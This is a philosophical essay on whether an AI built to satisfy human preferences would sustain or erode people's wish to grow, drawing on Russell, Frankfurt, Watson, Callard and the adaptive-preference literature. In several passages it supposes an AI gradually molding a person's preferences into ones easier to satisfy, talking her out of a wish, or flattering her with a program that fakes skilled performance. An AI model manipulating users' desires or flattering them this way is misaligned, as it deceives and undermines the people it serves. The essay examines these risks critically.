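# AI systems that change the higher-order desires they are meant to honor

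## The claim that an AI serving people's desires would help them grow

A preference-satisfying AI is a system whose goal is to bring about what people themselves want. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, think some version of this goal is right for very capable systems. An old worry is that people who got whatever they wanted would stop developing. A common reply is that people also want to develop, and even want to have better desires, so an AI that served their wants would help them do so. This reply assumes that people will keep wanting these things, but the AI's own service might weaken those wants.

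### A world that looks after people

The best-known design for such a system comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) that most AI systems pursue a fixed objective written in advance, and that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do enormous damage. He prefers machines that pursue people's own objectives. These machines would start out unsure what those objectives are and learn about them from human behavior, which he takes to include choices, requests, commands, and even doing nothing.

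Russell imagines that, if this works, everyone would have the equivalent of a whole organization of software agents and robots, which could design a bridge, cook dinner for a hundred guests or teach children to read. Raising everyone to the living standard of a fairly well-off American would take almost a tenfold rise in world output. He thinks general-purpose AI could achieve that just by making better use of existing technology.

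BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports a 2026 talk in Toronto by Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called a "godfather" of AI. He proposed training AI to have maternal instincts, with people in the position of the babies. One of his slides described an AI that wants humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Hinton presents happiness and development as going together, and the main question is whether they do.

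In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, puts humans in the role of the AI and has them serve ants, doing what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one of his imagined memoirs, the humans have covered Mars with laboratories, have started to intervene on meteorites and volcanoes, and are working out how to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes, all to keep the ants safe. The ants stay where they are, in unaltered ant hills, because the ant hill is a sacred concept that the humans may not modify. Conitzer remarks that the ants might at some level have liked to spread to other planets, even if their hills had to be slightly different.

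The worry here is about what happens to people even if AI stays under control and things go well. Russell fears "a race of lotus eaters", progressively enfeebled as machines take over the running of civilization. He points to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everyone and people pass the time giving and listening to lectures. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he estimates that human beings have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. He says they did so because everything would have fallen apart otherwise, a pressure that a sufficiently helpful AI would remove.

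### Getting what one wants

A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, whether or not the person feels anything. Someone who wants her brother to be safe has what she wants if he is safe, even if she never hears news of him. If he has drowned but a neighbor tells her he is fine, she feels satisfied even though her preference has not been met.

Philosophers have a standard test case for the difference between having pleasant experiences and satisfying desires: the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that someone inside the machine could no longer satisfy their desires in the real world. A person can also satisfy their desires without much pleasure. The paper takes an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, Stoicus, who can get everything he wants this way because he wants peace and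 contemplation and has no interest in sensory pleasure.

Desire satisfactionism is the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. It has been very popular among economists and philosophers, but it has obvious difficulties, some of which arise in ordinary software. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of users who prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Defenders of the theory often respond by counting only idealized desires, the ones a person would have if better informed. Some proposals for AI take the same approach, notably coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

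These distinctions matter because the seriousness of the worry about stagnation depends on the AI's goal. If the goal were pleasant feelings, the worry would be close to impossible to answer, since a drug might produce them. If the goal were a good life by some independent standard, the designers could include growth in that standard regardless of what people wanted. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences can't meet its goal just by producing pleasant feelings if people want other things, but its designers also can't build in growth regardless of what people want. If it helps people grow, it does so because they want to.

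### Wanting to want

Suppose a woman owns a cello but spends most evenings lying on the sofa, and enjoys it. She feels hardly any urge to practise, but she wishes she were the sort of person who comes home impatient to play.

Her taste for idle evenings is a first-order desire, a desire for something other than a desire. Her wish to feel drawn to the cello is a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. This differs from wanting to play well, which is a first-order desire she might have while hating every minute of practice. An AI that made her practise by locking up the television would improve her playing but do nothing to fulfil her second-order desire, because she would still rather be on the sofa.

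The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the distinction its standard form. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider sets out the vocabulary, including a refinement called a second-order volition. This is a wish that a particular desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually produces action. The cellist has a second-order volition too, since she would not be content with a faint desire to play if she spent every night on the sofa instead. Frankfurt's own leading case, summarized on a Pomona College course page, is an addict whose will is not the one the addict wants to have. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traces such desires to the ability to notice what one is feeling. A person who notices a feeling may want to stay the same or "may want to be different".

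Desires can have more than two levels. The cellist might also want never to lose her wish to be musical, which is a desire about a second-order desire. "Higher-order" covers the second level and everything above it. Real motivation is messier than a stack of levels. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and they place higher-order preferences among the identity commitments. But they agree that a person can hold several kinds of preference at once and that these can conflict, which is what matters for the cellist.

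Second-order desires also make it less puzzling that someone would choose to change their own preferences. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a forum post on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, takes up Russell's question of whether someone who prefers A to B could ever sensibly choose to start preferring B. The choice seems unwise, since the later self will pursue things that the present self ranks lower. But it makes sense for the cellist, who prefers the sofa and would gladly become someone who prefers the cello, because that is what she wants to want.

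### The reply from second-order desires

Russell has come closest to stating the reply in print. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that a machine built to realize human preferences would already have to account for the worry, because people "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled". Such a machine would sometimes refuse to help, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. Wiblin finds the comparison patronizing, and Russell partly agrees, saying that people are not the machines' children and do not want to be. Hinton is apparently less bothered by it. In Wiblin's own version of the reply, people would keep learning out of curiosity, and AI systems would invent very entertaining ways to teach them.

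Both versions are about keeping or gaining abilities, and neither mentions desires about desires. Including them makes the reply stronger, and it then goes roughly as follows. The cellist wants to become someone who wants to practise, and the AI's goal is to bring about what she prefers. If it gave her forty years of pleasant evenings but left her unchanged, it would have failed by its own standard, just as it would if she had asked for dinner and not got it. Most people have some desire to grow, to become more capable, wiser or better, including in what they want. So if humanity stagnated under the care of a preference-satisfying AI, that would be a sign that the AI was bad at satisfying preferences.

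Russell defines preferences as being "among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. This definition answers the objection that the cellist also wants her evenings on the sofa, and wants them more often. Simply adding up her urges would favor the sofa, but the AI has to compare one whole life with another, and a choice between sofa and cello on a given Tuesday is weak evidence of which life she prefers. She may well prefer the life in which she became musical, even though it contains a number of tedious Tuesdays. Her second-order desire helps the AI read her correctly because she has said which of the two competing desires she sides with.

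She has only said it, though, and anyone who watched her evenings would conclude that she likes spending them on the sofa. Russell answers that what people do often differs from what they prefer, and that AI could help them notice. A machine that treated every lapse as a considered preference would misunderstand people. Psychology gives him some support. Kanwal and Tran cite a good deal of research on present bias, the tendency to overweight immediate gratification even when it conflicts with one's own longer-term goals.

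The AI could not satisfy her wish by making her feel accomplished, either. She wants to have a certain desire, not just a pleasant impression of having it, in the same way that the neighbor's kind lie does not make the brother safe. If the AI did set out to help, it could presumably help a great deal by finding music that interests her, keeping the first weeks from being humiliating, and knowing when to leave her to struggle. Russell also reports a mathematical result that even machines that know nothing about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of actions open to the person. The result applies to a simplified model and is not directly about desires, but it does suggest that a machine of this type would not lean towards keeping people helpless.

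Perhaps the most attractive feature of the reply is that nobody has to decide on humanity's behalf that striving is better than lying on a sofa. When Wiblin raises the idea of an AI that aims at moral truth instead of human preferences, Russell objects that it makes no sense to want machines that do what one does not want. The reply is consistent with this objection, because the AI would help only people who already wish to grow.

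### The objection

An AI whose goal is to give people what they want will honor their desire to grow only while they have it. The comfortable life it provides may remove that desire, and its goal may give it no reason to prevent this.

Russell makes parts of the objection too, though he also supplies the reply. When Wiblin appeals to curiosity, Russell answers that how curious people are depends on their situation. What people find fulfilling depends on their culture, and the culture that rewards learning developed because learning was useful. Once it stops being useful, he says, "we might see it decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". He cites children raised by wolves, who do not take up physics, and a couple of novels. These examples are enough to show that curiosity needs a culture around it, but they are thin support for the claim that comfort would destroy curiosity in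 people who already have it. In *If We Succeed* he adds a more troubling possibility, that a machine might gradually mold a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

This objection is easily confused with two other complaints. The first is that an AI might ignore the desire for growth. Conitzer's humans do something like this to the ants when they guard the hill without ever considering whether the ants would have liked to leave it. Russell expects people to build AI that ignores the desire because they are short-sighted. Exertion is tiring, so they may ask for systems that are a little more helpful, and a little less concerned with human vigor, than would be good for them. The second complaint is that an AI might take the desire seriously but fail to satisfy it. For example, it might try to interest the cellist in practising but pick the wrong pieces and correct her too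 often, and after a year she might like the cello no better than before.

In both cases she still wants to want to practise. Her complaint is justified by the AI's own standard, and the remedy is a preference-satisfying AI that does its job better. The objection concerns a different case, in which the AI's service changes the desire. Her evenings are so agreeable, and so little depends on whether she ever plays, that over some years her wish to be musical fades, and she is left with no complaint. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns more generally that a system can become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

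Banning AI systems from changing people's desires would not solve the problem, or at least not simply. Satisfying the cellist's second-order desire means changing what she wants in the evenings, and she would thank the AI for that. The problem arises when the AI changes the second-order desire itself, which it was supposed to use to judge which changes she would welcome.

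## Desires about one's own desires and how they can be changed

An AI that sides with the cellist's wish to want to practise, over her liking for the sofa, treats that wish as more important. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of why it might be. He was writing about what makes someone a person and what free will requires, but the arguments over his account apply to the cellist almost unchanged.

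### Three addicts

Frankfurt set out the account in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A second-order desire is a second-order volition only if the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, so he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving arrives.

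A second-order volition also requires an existing first-order desire. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out must already have some desire to concentrate. The cellist meets this condition because she has a faint urge to play. If she lost the urge, she could still wish to have it, much as the physician wishes for a craving, but she could not want to act on an urge she didn't have.

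Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires and may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers which desire he would like to win. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons and thinks adults can be more or less wanton. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade.

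On Frankfurt's account, a person's will is free when he is free to want what he wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom, and so does the wanton, who has no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict's will is not free either, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Someone who is free both to do what he wants and to want what he wants to want has, in the words of the 1971 essay, "all the freedom it is possible to desire or to conceive".

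The cellist is a mild version of the unwilling addict. She could resist the sofa, but night after night she acts on a desire she would prefer not to act on.

### Whether the higher desire counts for more

Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict makes one of his desires more truly his own by siding with it. If Frankfurt is right, an AI has a good reason to side with the cellist's wish to want to practise. But he sets no standard for how people should form their second-order volitions. In a footnote he allows that a person may form them capriciously and irresponsibly, without serious thought about what is at stake. It isn't obvious why a whim about one's desires should outrank a considered desire for an evening's rest.

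Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. The cellist strongly wants the sofa, weakly wants to play, and wants the weaker desire to win. She may not care whether this last desire prevails, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires. One could reply that she does care, because she also wants to have her second-order desire. But that is a third-order desire, and Watson can ask whether she cares if it prevails, and ask the same at every higher level.

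Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he answered that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary because it seems to amount to refusing to go on to higher levels. He adds that if commitment is what matters, a person might as well commit herself directly to a course of action, such as playing the cello, which makes higher-order desires secondary. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also thinks Frankfurt's ways of stopping the regress seem makeshift.

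Frankfurt tried again in two later papers, which *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) critically examines in some detail. One of them compares the person to someone checking a sum. After repeating the calculation a few times, he may become confident that further checks would give the same answer. Stopping then is not arbitrary, because he has no doubt left to settle. In the same way, a person can decide without reservation which desire to endorse. Frankfurt calls this identifying with the desire.

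People make decisions they are not at ease with, so Frankfurt next proposed wholeheartedness, meaning that one's higher-order desires don't conflict and one is satisfied with them. He describes this satisfaction as "a matter of simply having no interest in making changes". This stops the regress, because someone can lack an interest in changing without having any further desire. Rostbøll objects that a person who simply finds she has no interest in change looks very much like the wanton. Frankfurt had insisted that the lack of interest must come from understanding and evaluating one's own condition, but Rostbøll can't see how anyone could do this without taking a stance on her condition, and Frankfurt was trying to avoid relying on such a stance.

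Wholeheartedness is a slightly awkward ideal for people who hope to grow, because many of them are ambivalent about changing. It does not rule growth out, since the cellist could be wholehearted about her wish to be musical. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* denies that wholeheartedness is an ideal at all, arguing that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being.

Watson's own proposal distinguishes desiring from valuing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both have these desires but see nothing good about acting on them. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. He considers an agent free if her values govern what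 she does.

On this view, people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than by inspecting their desires and choosing among them. If the cellist thinks that playing is worth spending her evenings on, the reasons that favor playing also favor wanting her desire to play to be the one she acts on. Her second-order volition follows from her judgment and gets its importance from it.

Watson's argument seems stronger here. A teenager who wishes he liked whisky only because his friends do has a second-order desire that deserves very little weight. The cellist's wish deserves more if it expresses what she thinks a good life for her would contain. The reply from second-order desires can still work with this correction, but the AI then has a harder job, because it has to find out what she values and cannot just look for higher-order desires. Watson mentions two things that would make this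 difficult. A strong desire can influence a person's judgment for as long as it lasts. Upbringing can also leave attitudes that sound like judgments. For example, someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

### Where the harmony came from

Suppose that someone cannot change the unwilling addict's craving but can influence his opinion of it. Over some months they play down the risks, introduce him to charming people who take the drug, and encourage him to think of the craving as part of his character. In the end he is delighted with it. He takes as much of the drug as before and still cannot stop, but he now has the will he wants. On Frankfurt's account, he used to take the drug against his will and now takes it of his own free will.

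Agreement between a person's levels of desire doesn't show how that agreement came about. Watson illustrates this with *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions its citizens to like the lives it has assigned them. The citizens might well have second-order volitions that govern what they do. Watson says indoctrination seems to need a different treatment from compulsion, and concedes that his own theory has the same gap. If conditioning can instill desires about desires, it can presumably also instill values, which the citizens would sincerely state in a cool moment.

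Frankfurt considers such a case in a footnote to his 1971 essay, where he imagines a willing addict whom another person deliberately made into an addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who each press a different switch at the same moment are both fully responsible for the light going on. In his later lectures, he argues more broadly that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whatever produced them. What matters is the present effort to manage oneself, "and not the story of how we came to be in the situation". Nobody designs their own will from scratch, and he sees no reason why causes outside a person's control, or even blind chance, could not produce a will that is in harmony with itself.

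Parents, books and neighbors do much to shape everyone's second-order desires, and a Pomona College course page raises the question of whether harmony that came from one's upbringing would count. If outside influence were enough to discredit a desire, few desires would be left. Rostbøll replies that one still needs to know how a person came to be satisfied. The willing addict may believe that he takes the drug simply because he wants to, when he has actually changed his opinion of the craving because he can't resist it. This resembles sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

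Rostbøll, borrowing from the philosopher Richard Double, asks whether the addict knows his own motives, is willing to examine his addiction impartially, can see that wanting a long life conflicts with endorsing a habit that shortens it, and can act on what he concludes. These questions would expose much self-deception, but they are less useful against a manipulator who leaves a person's faculties intact and changes only what the person cares about. Philosophers have proposed other tests of acceptable change for such cases.

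Even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, his view may do little to justify what the AI does. Suppose the AI ends the cellist's conflict by gradually talking her out of her wish to be musical. Afterwards she likes the sofa, is glad that she likes it, and could take up the cello tomorrow if she wanted to. She is freer than the willing addict because she has no compulsive craving, and she may be fully responsible for how she spends her evenings. But she had wanted to become someone who longs to play, and she has not become that person.

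Watson distinguishes satisfying a desire from merely eliminating it. A nagging desire gives a person a reason to get rid of it, which she can do by satisfying it or by other means, such as a tranquilizer or a cold shower. But normally, he says, "We aim to satisfy, not just eliminate, desire." People also value having some of their desires. Watson suggests that this is why it is uncomfortable to imagine a life in which insipid capsules provide all our nourishment and we never feel hungry. The cellist might likewise value having her wish, and think a future without it would be worse, however calm.

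Eliminating a wish is often much easier than satisfying it. The philosopher Greenspan, a former smoker, recalls failing to quit because writing a paper seemed to require cigarettes. She considers how a smoker might end the conflict between wanting to smoke and wanting to quit without actually quitting. The smoker could stop having any view about whether to be a smoker, which would make her a wanton on the subject, or she could block out the drawbacks of smoking and become content, which would make her a willing addict. Greenspan thinks the smoker should instead keep the wish to quit but put off quitting until the paper is done. An AI that measured its success by the absence of inner conflict would rank this option last of the three, because it leaves the conflict in place for a while.

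### Wanting something one cannot yet fully see

The cellist's wish could be for something definite, as it has seemed so far. Perhaps she played in a youth orchestra, remembers exactly what she loved about it, and wants the appetite back. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) calls this self-cultivation, which means deliberately producing in oneself a preference whose value one already appreciates. Callard's example is a person who joins a gym for her health and expects to grow to like exercise.

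But suppose the cellist never played seriously. Some of her friends hear something in Bach's cello suites that she does not, and she wants to become someone who hears it. Callard calls this aspiration and defines it as self-driven learning about what is valuable. Her *Proleptic Reasons* gives a nearly identical example of a person who sets out to appreciate classical music before she can fully see what is good about it. Such a person knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Part of her reason for practising appeals to her as she is now (she enjoys her friends' company, say), but she will fully understand the other part only if she succeeds.

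Callard adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson about how anyone could do this. If the cellist's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she valued all along. If they do not, they must have reached her by accident or from outside, and she has not changed herself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The cellist measures her efforts against the musician she hopes to become, whom she understands poorly at first and better as she goes on. Callard compares this to sailors rebuilding their boat at sea, who can turn a rowboat into a warship without ever stepping off it.

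The cellist now wants to hear what her friends hear. That desire is vague, but it seems to give a preference-satisfying AI enough to aim at, just as a diner can ask a waiter for something good and get it. A skeptic might say that the cellist's case is therefore just as ordinary. But while the diner can tell at the first bite whether the waiter chose well, the cellist can judge the result only after the process has changed her into the person who judges it.

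Callard argues that sound reasoning from a person's current desires cannot produce reasons of this kind. An AI could therefore know that the cellist wants to grow, and roughly in which direction, without being able to work out from her preferences what she would be like at the end. It could look to people who already love the instrument, as aspirants do themselves. According to Callard, aspirants rely on teachers, mentors and friends to care about the things they are still struggling to care about. These helpers assist the aspirant's own work without replacing it. An AI that simply installed a taste for Bach might give the cellist the desire she wanted, but she would not have learned anything about why it was worth having.

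Callard also thinks that aspirants do not fit Frankfurt's framework. The cellist neither identifies with the musician's way of valuing things nor feels alienated from it, because she has only partly acquired it. She is in conflict, and will be until she has finished acquiring it. Her later self's approval can't be the whole test of success, since a later self who was happy to stay on the sofa instead would also approve of how she had turned out. Callard also requires that the change be a case of learning.

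### How the wish can be lost

The cellist could lose her wish in at least five ways, and an AI that looked after her could contribute to any of them without opposing her.

The wish may fade because she does nothing with it. Frankfurt argues that caring normally prevents this. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it, so a person who cares feels it as a lapse when she neglects the desire, and is disposed to refresh it if it weakens. He contrasts this with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb, which nobody would mind losing. If the cellist cares about becoming musical, she will leave the cello case open in the hall or ask the AI to remind her. But she has to notice the lapse first, and an AI that fills her evenings agreeably may keep the cello from crossing her mind for months. Her wish to keep the wish is also a desire, and it can fade in the same way.

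She may also practise faithfully and never come to like it. Watson observes that some activities are valuable to people only because they have an appetite for them, and that someone with no appetite for food could not fully understand what others see in dining. After a year of practising scales without pleasure, the cellist may no longer be able to say what she was hoping for, and it is hard to keep wishing to want something without knowing what is appealing about it. The AI might cause this by helping too much. If it chose every fingering and smoothed over every wrong note, it might be doing the parts of the work that would have led her to like the instrument.

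Alternatively, she may stop believing that she can change, or that there is any point. Callard says that aspirants have to struggle against the message that a certain kind of value is "not for you", and that the struggle is harder when they believe it themselves. Greenspan's smoker does something similar when she decides that she is a smoker by temperament. An AI could have this effect by being honest. It might tell the cellist, accurately, that at her present rate she will play the first suite decently in nine years, and offer to play it beautifully for her whenever she likes in the meantime. Giving up may be sensible if the forecast is sound, but this is less clear if the AI based the forecast on how she spends her evenings and had arranged those evenings itself.

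An inferior substitute might eliminate the cellist's wish faster. Imagine a program that turns any movement of her bow into a fine performance and supplies a warm audience. She would go to bed every night feeling like a musician. Callard lists candy, television, video games and naps among the temptations aspirants face, all of which offer a kind of value that is easier to get and understand. The cellist is easy to mislead because her wish is open-ended. She does not yet know what the real thing is like, so she can't tell that this is not it. Frankfurt says that caring keeps a desire going at least until the person has reached the goal. It follows that if she wrongly believes she has reached it, she will stop renewing the desire. In Watson's terms, the program has eliminated her wish without satisfying it, although she would report that her wish had been satisfied.

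Finally, she may think it over and reject the wish, and nothing has gone wrong if she does. She might conclude that she had admired musicians more than music, or that the ambition was really her father's, and that she would do better to spend the time with her friends. Callard retells a story from the philosopher Jean Hampton about an investment banker who had wanted since his teens to be a clown. His parents discouraged it, he made a lot of money on Wall Street, and one day he quit and went to clown school. Suppose he had spent those years wishing that he loved banking. Losing that wish would have been good for him, and an AI that protected every desire for self-improvement would have helped keep him at the bank.

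An AI would therefore need to know whether the cellist had rejected her wish for good reasons or lost it in one of the other ways, and asking her may not reveal which. Callard notes that people can build an identity around not valuing something, and that some see their indifference to music as part of being unpretentious and straightforward. The cellist might sincerely describe herself that way after nine discouraging months with the forecast, or after a year with the flattering program.

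## Adaptive preferences, in deprivation and in comfort

The cellist may be sincere when she says she has no interest in becoming musical. Since the early 1980s, philosophers and economists have argued about how much weight to give a person's sincere preferences when her circumstances have shaped them. Most of their examples are people who are poor, dominated or shut out of something. The cellist is none of these, so some of their arguments don't apply well to her.

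### The fox and the grapes

The usual starting point is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, finds he can't reach them, and declares them too green and fit only for boors. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted in this way to what a person can get. He is criticizing utilitarians who think the best arrangement is the one that produces the most welfare, measured by satisfied wants. They would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never have them, and it is hard to justify his exclusion by a preference that the exclusion produced.

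Elster does not think people should go on wanting everything they can't have, and he opens his chapter with La Fontaine's question of whether the fox didn't do better to scorn the grapes than to complain. A runner whose knees have given out might decide to cultivate a love of swimming. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) explains that Elster calls this character planning and thinks it good for a person's autonomy, or at least not bad in the way that sour grapes are. Elster also accepts preferences that change through learning. Someone who has come to prefer the city after living in both the city and the country would probably keep that preference if she moved back, whereas the fox would presumably stop despising the grapes if he could reach them.

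Character planning is hard to distinguish from sour grapes. Colburn finds three answers in Elster's book. One is that sour grapes come from a merely causal process and character planning from conscious engineering, but planning has causes too. Another is that sour grapes work unconsciously, but hunger and sleepiness also arise without anyone deciding on them, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. The most promising answer is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences (higher-order desires) shape planned ones. By this test, the cellist would be planning her character if her second-order desire gave her a taste for practice.

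Colburn rejects this answer as well, using an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no disobedient desires, and this wish leads her to suppress her reluctance without noticing. Her meta-preference has shaped her desires, but the change still looks like damage.

Colburn proposes that sour grapes involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox has to believe that he rejects the grapes because of something about them. He could hardly go on believing this if he saw that he was calling them sour because he couldn't reach them. The runner, by contrast, can say exactly why she took up swimming and still carry on with it.

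In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), the philosopher Luc Bovens argues that a person's preferences fit together after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox, for example, presumably still likes ripe grapes and has only turned against the bunch it can't reach.

### Contentment in hardship

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people living in severe deprivation. One of his examples is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthy. They were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, and had presumably stopped thinking of poor health as something to complain about. People who have to live with hardship often come to want little and to be pleased with small mercies,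 so a measure based on their desires will make them look better off than they are.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought at one time that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot, and that she had to put up with it because she depended on her husband and had left her own family to live in his home. She did not think it violated her rights. Eventually she left. She now has firm views about her bodily integrity and spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases and goading the police to act.

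Nussbaum is also concerned with people who, unlike the fox who once wanted the grapes, never formed a wish because they grew up without the option. This may be true of some of Sen's widows. She and Sen both conclude that public policy should focus on what people are actually able to do and be, which they call capabilities. They can therefore say that the widows were badly off, whatever the widows themselves reported.

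### In defense of adapting

Adapting one's preferences is often sensible. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a teenager called Ann who longs to be the next big pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't fix. Zinke thinks Ann's parents should try to interest her in painting or sports, or perhaps introduce her to punk. Citing the philosopher Donald Bruckner, Zinke adds that Ann would do well to adapt her own preferences too.

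Bruckner argues that many preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if she reflected on it. She need not have actually done so, and few people do. The test seems right for Ann, who at thirty will probably be glad that she paints. It is less reassuring in Vasanti's case. During the years when she saw abuse as a woman's lot, she might have reflected on her willingness to stay and endorsed it, because the beliefs she would have used to judge it had also adapted.

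Another philosopher, Dale Dorsey, thinks the category of adaptive preferences is a distraction. Calling a preference adaptive tells us something about its history, and Dorsey denies that this by itself settles how much the preference should count. When an adaptive preference does seem a poor guide to someone's good, he attributes this to some other fault, such as the person being misinformed or the preference conflicting with what she really values. Preferences that aren't adaptive can have the same faults.

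Adaptive preferences also don't seem to be necessarily bad for the people who have them. If the grapes will always be out of reach, the fox is better off not longing for them. His peace of mind depends on a false belief about the grapes, but that belief does him fairly little harm. Vasanti suffered far more, but mostly because of what her husband was doing to her. Her resignation was bad for her because it helped keep her with him.

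If Bruckner and Dorsey are even roughly right, showing that the cellist's contentment adapted to her circumstances is not enough to dismiss it. A critic would also have to say what was wrong with the way it adapted, or with what she ended up wanting.

### When the grapes hang within reach

Suppose the cellist's wish to be musical has faded because her evenings are pleasant and nothing depends on whether she plays. On the standard definition, this is not an adaptive preference, or "sour grapes". Colburn describes an adaptive preference as one that a person has because she believes certain options are unavailable, but the cellist has more options than ever. She owns the instrument, has no job to take up her days, and can have lessons at any hour from a teacher who never tires of her.

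One could object that this counts her options too crudely. Before the AI, she might have learned to play and supplied the music at her sister's wedding. Now anyone can have superb wedding music by asking for it. She could still play, but her family would be doing her a favor by letting her. If she had hoped to be needed as a musician, abundance has removed that option, and her wish has adapted to the loss in the ordinary way. But the objection doesn't apply if she only wanted to hear what her friends hear in Bach. She could still learn to hear it, and that wish may fade all the same.

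The cellist's preferences also changed in an unusual direction. As Colburn reports, Elster thinks that sour grapes usually lower a person's opinion of what she can't have, while character planning raises her opinion of what she can. The cellist didn't plan her change, but she now thinks more highly of the sofa, as she would if she had planned it.

Colburn's test gives different results depending on how she lost the wish. If it simply faded, she might agree when told so, as people often do when they have drifted away from something they used to care about. An explanation that she can accept without changing her mind is not covert in Colburn's sense. The explanation is covert in the case of the program that turned her bowing into fine performances. She stopped wishing to be musical because she thought she had become a musician, and she could not go on thinking so once she knew what the program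 was doing. The discouraging forecast falls in between. She might reconsider if she learned that the AI had based it on evenings it had arranged itself, or she might feel that nine years is a long time in any case.

Elster's test about drives and meta-preferences supports a critic of comfort. The person's liking for the sofa wore down her wish to like something else, so a drive shaped her desires. But Friedman's example counts against this test too. Suppose the obedient wife disliked the dishes so much that she eventually stopped wishing to be obedient. A drive would again have worn down a second-order desire, but most people would congratulate her.

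The coherence test detects the cellist's change only while it is happening. For a year or two she may admire her friends who play, think their lives richer for it, and insist that playing would be pointless for her. Those attitudes don't fit together well. Later she stops admiring those friends, and her preferences are then as coherent as anyone's.

A more recent account may catch some cases that coherence misses. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* finds that some adaptive preferences involve a peculiar error of reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. The cellist might say that she always wanted a life full of music and that she has one, since the AI plays her the suites every night. But she once used "full of music" to mean that she would be making it. An advantage of this account is that she could recognize the slip herself if someone pointed it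 out. The account doesn't apply if she gives no reasons, and people who have drifted away from a hobby often have none.

Sen and Nussbaum's approach is less useful for her case than it was for the widows. Its test is whether people are able to do things, and they remain free not to do them. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, and someone with a cello may choose to lie down instead of playing it. By this test, there would be grounds for concern if her ability to learn wasted away, but not merely because she had lost the wish to use it.

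Comfort differs from deprivation in two further ways. A doctor could have examined the widows and found that they were ill, but no comparable examination would show that the cellist is badly off unless the examiner already thought that growth was good for people whether or not they wanted it. Even in her most resigned years, Vasanti thought that being hit was painful and bad, so an AI serving her preferences would have had a complaint to act on, whereas the cellist has none left.

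Vasanti's later views also count as evidence about her earlier ones. Once she was out of the marriage and had met women who thought differently, she rejected what she used to believe. The same check is hard to design for the cellist because her options are already open. Someone could make her life less comfortable to see whether her ambition returned, but if it did, this might only show that discomfort makes people ambitious. There would be no more reason to call her preferences undistorted in discomfort than in comfort.

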